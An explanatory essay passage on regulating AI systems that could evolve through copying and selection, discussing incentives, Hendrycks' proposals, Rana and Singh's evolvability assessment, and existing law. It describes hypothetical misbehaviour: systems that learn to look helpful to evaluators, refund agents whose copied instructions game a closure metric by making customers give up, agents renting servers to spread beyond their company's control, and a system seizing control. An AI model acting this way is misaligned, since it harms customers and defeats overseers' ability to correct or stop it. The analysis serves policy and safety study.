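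The checking is subject to the free-rider problem described earlier. Suppose AI activity would be worth £100 a year to each person if all of it were helpful, checking which systems are helpful costs £5 a year, and people who don't check miss 10 per cent of whatever benefit there is. When half of AI activity is helpful, checking saves a person £5, exactly what it costs. Below that level it costs more than it saves, so people stop checking, and AI systems lose their incentive to help.

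A public agency could avoid this problem by doing the checking once for everyone and charging taxpayers or AI companies for it, but systems would then have only one evaluator to deceive. The formula for rewards treats mistakes as random, whereas a system that had learned to look helpful would receive the reward every time. Lo and Zhao assume that systems able to fool the tests before deployment cannot fool the people who later decide on rewards and repairs. That assumption is more plausible if the agency measures how customers fare over the following months than if it relies on what the systems report.

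Repair is harder to use as an incentive than extra resources are. If a harmful system also runs a hospital's records, the hospital will want it working again immediately. The incentive also weakens as systems become able to repair themselves, so it depends partly on limits on their independence.

The rewards should be in place before direct control ends. In the earlier example of erosion, helpful systems fell from 90 to 41 per cent of the population over 50 AI generations without such rewards. If people then introduced rewards that gave helpful systems a 5 per cent advantage, those systems would need about 53 more generations to return to 90 per cent. If they had died out by then, they could recover only if someone built new ones.

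### Limits on competition and the shaping of motives

In 2023, Hendrycks proposed intervening in both the competition among AI developers and the systems themselves. His proposals include carefully designing AI agents' motives, constraining their actions, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

Limiting competition removes the advantage of carelessness. Suppose two companies are the same size, and one grows by 50 per cent a year while the other spends more on safety and grows by 40 per cent. After ten years the careless company is about twice as large as the other. If a law makes both companies do the same safety work, their growth rates become equal, even if the careless company's managers are no more concerned about safety than before.

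Enforcement can also change which agents are profitable. In the earlier example, an illegal shortcut brought in 10 and carried a fine of 50, so an unscrupulous agent profited from it if the chance of getting caught was below 20 per cent. A fine of 200 would lower that threshold to 5 per cent. But regulators have to detect violations, which may be harder with AI agents than it was in aviation or nuclear power. A national law also does not restrain companies and governments in other countries. Agreements to limit competition could leave a few companies with a great deal of power.

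Shaping the motives of AI systems changes which variants selection can act on. This could help even if selection favours selfishness, because a trait that is selfish in the biologists' sense, such as parental love, can still involve real concern for others. If people preferred to keep AI systems that cared about them, caring would help those systems spread.

People can observe a system's conduct but not its motives, and that conduct may change again if a company later trains the model for something else. Good motives also do not guarantee restraint, since a system that cared about people might decide to seize control before a worse system did. Some harm involves no motives at all. Cyanobacteria, for example, made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life as they spread and produced oxygen.

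### The assessment of evolvability

In July 2026, Rana and Singh proposed that regulators add an "evolvability risk assessment" to their existing checks. Inspectors would determine whether an AI system, together with its tools and stored instructions, has all five requirements for evolution listed earlier: copying, inheritance, variation, selection and access to outside resources. The system would not need to be exceptionally capable to cause concern.

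Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing how each version of an agent's instructions, memory and tools descended from earlier ones. They would tie permission to release a system to definite conditions:

- Agents may not obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision.
- Every variant carries a digital signature that people can revoke.
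- Agents run in isolated environments, and an independent log records their riskier actions.
- The developer tests, by a method fixed in advance, whether agents still accept shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

As an example of how the assessment might work, suppose a travel company has 100 agents that handle refund requests. They all run on the same model, whose weights never change, but each agent follows its own page of instructions. At the end of each day, an agent can rewrite its page or replace it with another agent's. Every agent can see how many requests each agent has closed.

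The inspector first checks what the agents copy. They copy pages of instructions, so those pages could evolve. A test for self-replicating models would miss this, because the agents cannot copy the model or start new agents.

The pages also allow inheritance, because they remain in place overnight and a copy includes every change that earlier agents made. If the company restored an approved page each morning, changes would disappear within a day and could not build up.

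The agents also create variation by writing new instructions. They can work out which changes are likely to close more requests, so useful variants may appear much faster than through random copying errors. If the agents could choose only among three pages written by staff, selection could make one page more common but could not produce anything new.

The last condition is selection, and the agents meet it because they prefer to copy pages from the agents that have closed the most requests. Suppose two pages tell customers to submit their claim again by post. Many customers give up, and the agents count those requests as closed. If the ratio of pages with this instruction to pages without it grows by a factor of 1.2 each week, 11 of the 100 agents use the instruction after ten weeks, 44 after twenty and 83 after thirty, although nobody at the company chose this policy.

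Risk therefore first rises when the agents begin copying pages according to their scores, because the other conditions are already present. At this stage the danger is to customers' money, not to human survival. The company can still end the trend by restoring the approved page. It could keep the trend from recurring by scoring agents on whether customers received what they were owed.

The risk rises much further if the company gives the agents access to outside resources, for example by letting them rent servers and start more agents. A page can then spread if it contains an instruction to start another agent with the same instructions, even if it closes no requests. If the number of such agents doubles every week, one becomes 1,024 after ten weeks. The breeder setting would have become an ecosystem setting, because a page's spread would no longer depend on the company's criterion. Restoring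 the approved page on the company's own computers would not affect agents elsewhere.

Rana and Singh's conditions would help at both stages. Lineage records would let staff trace the instruction about postal claims to the pages where it began and revoke every page descended from them. The ban on obtaining cloud computing would stop the agents from renting servers, provided the company enforced it through their permissions rather than only writing it into pages the agents could edit.

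The proposal is a short letter without data, and it does not say how much copying or selection is too much. A harmless group of agents that share formatting tips could meet the first four conditions. Inspectors would have to tell it apart from the refund agents by checking what the scores reward and what the agents can access. The records would also depend on developers' cooperation, and people who modify published models in private have little reason to cooperate.

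### Existing rules on self-replication

According to Rana and Singh, many current frameworks concentrate on a system's intended use, its capabilities, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. They cite the European Union's AI Act and the voluntary risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They consider these checks necessary but think the checks alone would not reveal that a system had become a population of lasting, modifiable agents subject to selection.

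The preamble to the AI Act lists models making copies of themselves among the risks that deserve attention, and since August 2025 the Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act therefore gives providers a reason to examine self-replication but does not ban it. In many countries, computer misuse laws also make it a crime to release a program that breaks into other people's machines. Prosecutors can use these laws against whoever released an AI worm, but the worm could keep spreading after that person's arrest.

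Company frameworks are easier to change than laws. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set formal thresholds for biological and cyber risks but not for autonomous replication, which it named as an area for research.

### Strict control now or ordinary oversight

Müller and his co-authors want regulation immediately. They compare the present with the time before Covid, when scientists already knew how animal viruses could reach people and stricter rules could have restricted those routes. They concede that the coronavirus had already evolved without human control, whereas AI systems may be only starting to. Boudry, who thinks people still control the reproduction of AI systems, would rely largely on ordinary oversight for now, along with a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

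One of Boudry's own observations favours early action. He notes that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. If an evolving population of AI systems would be similarly hard to remove, waiting until it exists could be a serious mistake. In October, Anthropic warned that small models might soon copy themselves without help. If that is right, there is less time to act than Boudry's argument assumes, although Anthropic's tests used simplified networks.

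People need less certainty about a risk to justify a cheap measure than an expensive one. Suppose an escape would cause £100 billion of damage, and a measure would halve its probability. If the measure costs £10 million a year, it is worthwhile when the annual probability of an escape is above 0.02 per cent. If it costs £10 billion a year, the probability has to be above 20 per cent. Müller and his co-authors would object that the damage might include the collapse of society, and that a large enough loss would justify the expensive measure even at a very low probability. But nobody has a reliable estimate of the loss or its probability, and the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction.

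The case for acting now is therefore strongest for measures that impose little burden but are hard to introduce later, such as forbidding agents to rent servers without approval, signing approved versions and keeping lineage records. These measures also include a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, since few legitimate products need that ability. The present evidence does not justify absolute control over every copy of every model, which would be far more burdensome because it would stop researchers and small companies from freely using published weights, and would be very hard to enforce.
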